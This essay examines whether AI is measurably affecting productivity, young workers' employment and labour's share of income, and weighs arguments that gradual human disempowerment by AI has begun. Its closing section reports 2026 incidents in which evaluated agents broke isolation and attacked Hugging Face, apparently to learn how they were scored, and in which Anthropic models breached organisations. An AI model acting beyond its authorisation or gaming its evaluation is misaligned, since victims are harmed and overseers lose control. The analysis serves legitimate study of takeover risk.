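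Differences between industries don't settle whether AI is raising productivity either. Manufacturing productivity rose only 0.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and factories use AI less than offices do. But manufacturing productivity fell in 2023, when hardly any business could have gained much from generative AI, so low AI use may not explain the slow growth.

### Building data centres and using them

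US productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the rise to heavy business investment in AI. But productivity grew only 1.9 percent over the year, and The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* described AI adoption as limited but rising, mostly in large firms. Heavy investment in AI is also not evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

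Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips. GDP rises by $40 million, since statisticians subtract imports. Builders and electricians put in many hours to produce that $40 million, so output per hour may barely change. Once the centre opens, it sells a lot of computing with very few staff, which raises national output per hour. Economists call this capital deepening, and an automated oil refinery has the same effect. AI companies promise a different gain, in which an insurer or a law firm that rents the computing gets more done with the same people and equipment.

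If construction stopped, GDP would lose the first contribution immediately, but the third would continue as long as customers kept using what already existed. So a boom in data-centre construction could make AI look more useful than it is, and a collapse could make it look less useful. Total factor productivity would help separate the two contributions because it accounts for growth in equipment, but the Bureau's quarterly release covers only output per hour.

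### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of an effect on employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University tracked employment by age and occupation in records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. There was no similar fall for older workers in the same occupations. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the researchers put the gap at 19 percent.

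The 19 percent gap compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed ones, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. For example, if employment rose from 100 to 110 in the less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed ones, employment in the exposed jobs would be 19 percent lower. Companies can shrink this group without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer graduates as existing staff age out of it.

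The gap is also small compared with the whole labour market. Suppose 7 percent of American workers are aged 22 to 25, and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall would then be 0.07 × 0.2 × 0.19, or about 0.27 percent of all jobs. Total employment can change by that much in a few months for other reasons, so a serious problem for one group of graduates could easily go unnoticed in the national figures.

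It is less certain whether AI caused the gap. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same company, so falling sales at some companies can't explain the gap. But a company that needs to save money may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. A US tax change that year also made software development more expensive by requiring companies to deduct its cost over several years.

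These explanations have weakened over time. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in 2025, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate has fallen from a peak above 5 percent to between 3.75 and 4 percent, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports. If either had been the main cause, the gap should have started to close, perhaps after a delay, but it has grown. Moving junior work abroad remains a possible cause, and US payroll data don't show whether a task went to software or to India.

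### What Danish records show

A more direct test is possible in Denmark, because researchers there can link people's survey answers about AI to government records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers, journalists and accountants. It then compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and made the same comparison between workplaces.

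They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations by the end of 2024. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their hours on average, but only a small fraction of that saving had turned into higher pay.

This is better evidence about cause than the American study, which measures how exposed an occupation is to AI but not whether anybody in it used AI. But the Danish data end in 2024, before agents were common, and the study's main results are about the average worker. Comparing chatbot users with non-users at work also can't show what happened to young people who weren't hired, because they had no job in which to use a chatbot. German factories had adjusted to robots in much the same way, hiring fewer young people while existing staff kept their jobs.

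The two studies can therefore both be right, since AI may have done little to people who already had jobs while making it harder for some young Americans to get a first one. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution, also found no broad disruption across the US labour market. It measured the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs from before ChatGPT. The mix had shifted only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and some of that shift had begun before ChatGPT came out.

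### Labour's share of income

Workers could also lose out while keeping their jobs, if more of the income from production went to the owners of companies and machines. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0 percent of business output as pay and benefits, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Workers' share of income falls when their pay doesn't keep up with what they produce. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, while pay per hour rose 1.0 percent after consumer price inflation (4.5 percent before it).

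Reports of record lows need careful reading because the Bureau keeps revising the series. Popular Information reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, Indeed Hiring Lab reported a record low of 54.1 percent, which is higher. Both can be correct only if the Bureau raised its earlier figures in between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first published 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, so the later 53.0 percent doesn't show that workers gained.

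The long decline in the labour share is much larger than these revisions, and it began well before generative AI. The share was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century, then fell steeply after 2000 to around 57 percent by the early 2010s. In a 2016 paper, Syverson reasoned that if companies had been paying workers to make products that they gave away, labour income should have been unusually high. He found that it had fallen, while profits were unusually high.

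Economists have several explanations for the decline in labor's share of income. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of it to how statisticians estimate the earnings of the self-employed, and suggests that offshoring explains much of the rest. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) points to cheaper computers and machinery, which encouraged companies to replace workers with equipment. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) finds that business moved to very large companies that need few workers for each dollar of sales.

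Workers' share of income was already falling before AI could have affected it, so older automation may have helped to lower it. French factories that bought robots did pay out a smaller share of their income to workers. AI could be adding to the decline now, but researchers can't tell how much without comparing industries or companies that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't.

The sums involved in algorithmic pay, such as Uber's, are far too small to have contributed much to the labour share's record low, though Popular Information calls it "one likely factor". One estimate, probably too high, is that Uber's drivers worldwide lost $8.7 billion in a year. Even if that were right and all of them worked in the United States, where business output is roughly $23 trillion a year, the loss would lower the labour share by only about 0.04 percentage points. Hardly any of that would appear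 in the official figure, because most American Uber drivers count as self-employed, and the Bureau doesn't measure what self-employed people earn for their work. It assumes that they make as much per hour as employees do.

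## Does this amount to a gradual takeover already under way?

The strongest claim about hidden automation is that people are slowly losing control without anyone seizing power at a particular moment, a process called gradual disempowerment. If the claim is right, automation's most important effect might not show up in productivity or employment figures for years. Supporters disagree about whether the process has started, and critics doubt that it could go as far as supporters fear.

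### Why institutions need people

The best-known version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
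3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people lose much of their influence over these systems.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses add up, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

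The argument depends mostly on the second step. An employer who treats staff badly enough loses them. A government needs taxes from people's wages, and it needs clerks and soldiers willing to carry out its orders. Even ideas depend on people's work, since a movement that persuaded all its followers to stop working would soon run out of money. People have this influence without organising or even thinking about it, so it is easy to overlook.

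Competition explains why nobody would stop the process. Suppose one insurer pays staff $40 to handle each claim, and another pays $5 a claim for software that does the same job. The first insurer's managers may want to keep their staff, but customers will leave for cheaper policies and shareholders may replace the managers. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. People could lose influence this way even if nobody wants them to and the software does exactly what its owner asks.

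The losses could then reinforce one another. The second insurer can use some of its savings to lobby for looser rules on automated claims. As wages shrink, the government gets more of its revenue from companies like the insurer and has less reason to listen to workers. If AI also writes much of what people read, voters may come to see this as normal.

Kulveit and colleagues present most of the argument as a warning about the future. They name trading, logistics and recommendations as areas where people already delegate decisions to software, but the replacement of most human labour and thought still lies ahead. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Rising incomes would therefore be evidence against only absolute disempowerment. In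 both this paper and its conference version, *Position* (2025), they argue from incentives and history and report no experiments.

### Christiano's account of slow failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar process six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. Police can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and an investor can check her wealth on paper more easily than her control over what her companies do. Machine learning should widen this gap because it tries many strategies and keeps those that score well. Software that advised a police force could, for instance, recommend making it harder to complain because that is the easiest way to reduce complaints.

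At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become so complicated that correcting them required more software, which would also pursue a measurable target. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano expected there might be no clear moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or managers serving themselves instead of their shareholders.

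Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a change would be hard to undo. Once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, they would have no other workforce to turn to. Counting those employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

In 2019, Christiano described what happens if engineers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if engineers succeed, because AI that obeys a company can still weaken the position of everyone who works there.

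Christiano's account is hard to test against the present, because if the early stages of a takeover look like ordinary lobbying, such lobbying can't be evidence that one has begun.

### People who think it has begun

*Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that disempowerment already happens whenever people lose influence over their lives or over systems they take part in. Its examples include chatbot addiction, the concentration of wealth, automated surveillance, military drones and recommendation algorithms. The essay calls these a "mild preview" and concedes that things may not be that bad yet in most places.

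The essay's definition is so broad that it also covers job seekers who spend years collecting degrees because rival applicants do, which has nothing to do with AI. Disempowerment in this sense has certainly begun, but it began long before computers, so the definition doesn't help us tell whether AI has changed anything.

One of the paper's co-authors made a narrower claim in a forum discussion, writing that the dynamics of gradual disempowerment "are already at play" and pointing to the race between AI developers. This claim is easier to defend because it requires only that competition already pushes people to hand over more control than they otherwise would, not that they have already lost it.

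In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario. Unless something more dramatic happens first, he expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power in a vicious cycle. His forecast is about AI becoming much more capable than people, so it doesn't show that the process has started.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the decline may have started before AI. It disputes the first step of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, that institutions serve people fairly well, and offers evidence from three areas of American life:

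- In education, the share of adults in the lowest literacy group rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023.
- In the media, regulators in 1987 dropped a rule that required broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, and a few large companies later bought up much of the industry.
- In government, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost.

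The essay concludes that institutions were already putting measurable results ahead of their purpose, which would help dependence on AI spread faster. But its evidence for a long decline is uneven. Gilens and Page studied a single period, so their result suggests that the public had little influence then, but not that it once had more. Weaker reading skills would make it harder for citizens to hold anyone to account, but the figures don't link the weaker skills to automation.

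The essay is more convincing as a correction to the paper. If institutions already served many people badly, those people have less influence left to lose and may find it harder to notice losing it.

### Would owners keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that people could lose their wages without losing their income. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, with 53 going to workers and 47 to owners. If AI takes over all the work and output doubles to 200, wages fall to zero, but all 200 units still go to people because people own the companies. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that.

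The owners might be a small group. According to the post, this would concentrate power but probably not cause everyone to lose it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, then agree to prevent it. Consumers would still have money, so companies would still have to make films and products that people liked. Because the process is slow, people would also have time to understand it and respond.

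The paper's co-authors replied to each part of this argument. Property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages would rely on the state much more heavily. A pensioner who loses her pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she can't earn more. Consumers with money also might not know what they wanted, because people get many of their preferences from the culture around them, most of which AI would be producing.

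Voters and politicians might also keep their formal power but lose real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. A co-author asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, elected leaders might approve whatever it proposed, but if it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

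Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, and later monarchs gave up their powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. On that reading, this history looks more like an open takeover than a gradual one.

The reply about enforcement is the strongest because it holds however well AI behaves. But it describes a future in which few people earn wages, whereas American workers still receive 53 percent of business output. So far, automated systems have mostly moved money between people. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about coordinated rents, for example, the software raised landlords' income at their tenants' expense. That is evidence of power becoming concentrated among people, as predicted in the forum post, rather than passing to AI.

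### Slow adoption and sudden changes of authority

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technology spreads only as fast as people, companies and laws can change. They also expect companies to keep control of AI because a system that makes uncontrolled mistakes is a bad product. They think more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

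*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the gradual scenarios for a related reason: they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stopped improving while it still needed a lot of help, employers would continue to need people, and the argument would fail at its third step.

Business surveys support the claim that adoption is slow. Most American firms that use AI do so in three business functions or fewer, and generative AI saves workers only about 2 percent of their work hours.

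Slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment but might not prevent it, since a process that takes fifty years is still gradual. A stronger reply to the argument from slow adoption is that authority can change quickly once software is in place. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on some plans, software took over most approvals without users having to buy or learn anything. Adoption surveys would miss such a change because these customers were already using the product.

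Institutions may also adapt in ways that leave people with less control. With Robodebt, for example, the Australian government adapted its debt recovery to cheap data matching by removing most of the staff checks.

### Corporations as slow AI

In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" because they put growth ahead of moral considerations and escape the control of the people who nominally run them (Boing Boing, 2017). Stross meant this as a warning, but it can also support an objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment. No individual has ever controlled the price of bread or a large ministry. If losing control to an impersonal system counts as a takeover, it happened centuries ago, and people survived it and many became much richer.

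The reply is that older impersonal systems were made of people. Clerks can leak documents, soldiers can refuse to fire and dockers can strike, but software does none of these things on workers' behalf. A participant in the forum discussion argued that even terrible governments needed their people, and so have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of them.

History supports this only partly. The Soviet Union and China both let millions of peasants starve in the twentieth century while relying on their labour, so being needed is a weak protection. But weak protection may be better than none, and AI could remove it without replacing it. The objection does show that an institution beyond any individual's control isn't evidence of a new process. To show that AI has changed something, a supporter would have to point to a power people once had over the institution and lost because of the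 software.

### Four tests

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose their influence, and they have no realistic way to get it back. People routinely delegate decisions but keep the power to change the rules, so delegation alone isn't enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would separate people's contribution to the economy from AI's, but official statistics don't yet do this. Four questions can be asked of individual systems now:

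- Could people stop the system, and what would it cost them?
- Do they overrule it when it is wrong?
- Do its results still follow what people need?
- Have people lost income or bargaining power because of it?

An automated system could fail only one of the four tests, but a takeover in Kulveit and colleagues' sense would eventually fail all of them.

### Trading

Trading is the clearest case of software acting without a person approving each decision. An exchange can halt trading within moments, but a single firm can't realistically go back to setting prices by hand, because faster rivals would take its business.

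But if every firm went back to slower trading at the same time, the cost might be modest. Suppose the gap between the buying and selling prices of a $100 share grew from two cents to ten. Someone who bought a share and sold it straight away would lose 0.1 percent of its value instead of 0.02 percent. These figures are invented, and some kinds of trading would disappear altogether. Still, the example suggests that people have collective control through regulators and exchanges, even though individual firms can't go back alone because of competition.

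People overrule trading software mainly through limits set in advance, and only some of those limits worked in the 2010 flash crash. There is little public evidence of how often traders step in at other times, so the second test has no clear result.

Algorithmic trading has made it cheaper for investors, including pension funds, to buy and sell in normal conditions, so its results mostly still serve people. Electronic trading replaced the traders who used to shout orders across exchange floors, but they were a small group, and their job losses are weak evidence that other people's bargaining power has fallen.

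### Credit

Having people make lending decisions again would cost more, as a share of the loan, for small loans. Suppose a lender pays an underwriter $50 an hour. Two extra hours on a $300,000 mortgage would cost $100, or about 0.03 percent of the loan. On a $200 loan from a phone app, even 15 minutes would cost $12.50, or about 6 percent of the loan. Lenders could therefore afford to have people decide on mortgages again, but many small instant loans would disappear, and nobody could check every card payment by hand.

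Besides money, the lender would need people who could judge a borrower without the program, and these skills fade when nobody uses them. British financial firms often have a limited understanding of the AI they buy, which would make it harder to replace. An American mortgage lender that ignored its underwriting program might also struggle to sell its loans.

Public data don't show how often American mortgage lenders overrule their software. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because staff should rarely overrule a program that is usually right. A more useful test would be to add deliberately wrong recommendations to the files underwriters review and count how many they catch. The technical fault at the Pennsylvania child-protection hotline was an accidental test of this kind, and staff there noticed many of the wrong scores. A bank could use invented applicants so that missed errors wouldn't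 harm real borrowers.

Automated credit has been good for lenders and, if Freddie Mac's own researchers are right, for some borrowers. People whom the software wrongly refuses are much harder to identify, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid. Applicants also lose something if they can no longer explain their circumstances to an employee who can change the decision. But those who could once argue with a bank manager were also subject to his prejudices, so it is unclear whether borrowers as a group have lost bargaining power.

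### Office work

Most office workers could stop using generative AI with little disruption, since it saves them less than an hour a week on average. Software written by AI is a partial exception, because a company that cancels its chatbot subscription can still depend on hundreds of programs that none of its employees has read closely.

Workers rarely change AI output much, and some may not be checking it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can weaken users' control over their own judgments and actions, describes how such habits could spread. Before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. Employers may choose the AI users' work because it costs less, even if it reflects those users' values less. Much of the economy's work could then gradually stop reflecting what people value, even if a person signed every piece of it.

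The study's argument is conditional, and there is little evidence yet that work has drifted in this way. The false claims that researchers found in AI-generated newspaper articles may be an example of cheaper work that serves readers worse. But a publisher that wants fewer errors can hire an editor, and readers can cancel their subscriptions if they find out about the errors.

The clearest warning sign for income and bargaining power is in office work, where the employment gap for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI is widening. But AI may not be the main cause of that gap, the Danish study found no significant effect on people already in work, and labour's share of income began to fall long before generative AI.

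The fall in junior jobs also matters for the first test. Junior programmers and analysts learn to judge work by doing it themselves. If companies stop hiring them, nobody will notice a shortage of experienced staff for perhaps ten years. By then, doing without AI could be much more expensive than it is now, even if each year's hiring decision looked harmless.

### What AI's presence and normal statistics can show

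Widespread use of AI can't show that a takeover has begun, because AI would also be widespread if people had it firmly under control. Normal productivity and employment figures don't rule one out either. Suppose people could no longer take back control of 0.1 percent of the economy's important decisions, and that this share doubled every two years. After ten years it would be only 3.2 percent, and national statistics could still look normal, but it would reach 100 percent after about twenty.

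They would look equally normal if the share stayed at 0.1 percent forever. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how little such evidence should change anyone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a takeover has begun / probability of the evidence if it has not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an early stage of a takeover has begun, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). She thinks there is a 90 percent chance of seeing normal statistics if it has begun and a 95 percent chance if it hasn't. If she then sees normal statistics, her new odds are 0.25 × 0.90/0.95, or about 0.237, and her estimate falls from 20 to about 19 percent.

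Other evidence could change her estimate much more. Suppose several large lenders tried to return to human underwriting after a scandal and found that they couldn't. If she thought this was four times as likely if a takeover had begun as if it hadn't, her odds would rise to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the lenders made the switch within a few months at little cost, her estimate should fall. These numbers are invented, but people who believe the process has begun should be able to name findings that would change their minds. Otherwise their claim would fit any set of facts, and no statistic could support it.

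### Agents acting without permission

Several incidents in 2026 involved a different kind of loss of control. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported.

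These agents did things that nobody had authorised, and their developers wanted them to stop. Gradual disempowerment happens through authorised use, as when a landlord accepts the rent that software recommends or an insurer automates claims. A company could prevent every unauthorised action by its agents and still contribute to gradual disempowerment by selling them to employers who use them to replace staff.

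The incidents still bear on whether people can stop AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not learn until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. It could still stop them, but the damage was already done. It then moved to contain them and later paused some training for two weeks.

The incident also has something in common with Christiano's slow failure. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, so they may have been pursuing a measurable target instead of what the testers wanted. Competition also links the two problems, because a company that feared losing customers to a rival during a two-week pause might be slower to order one.
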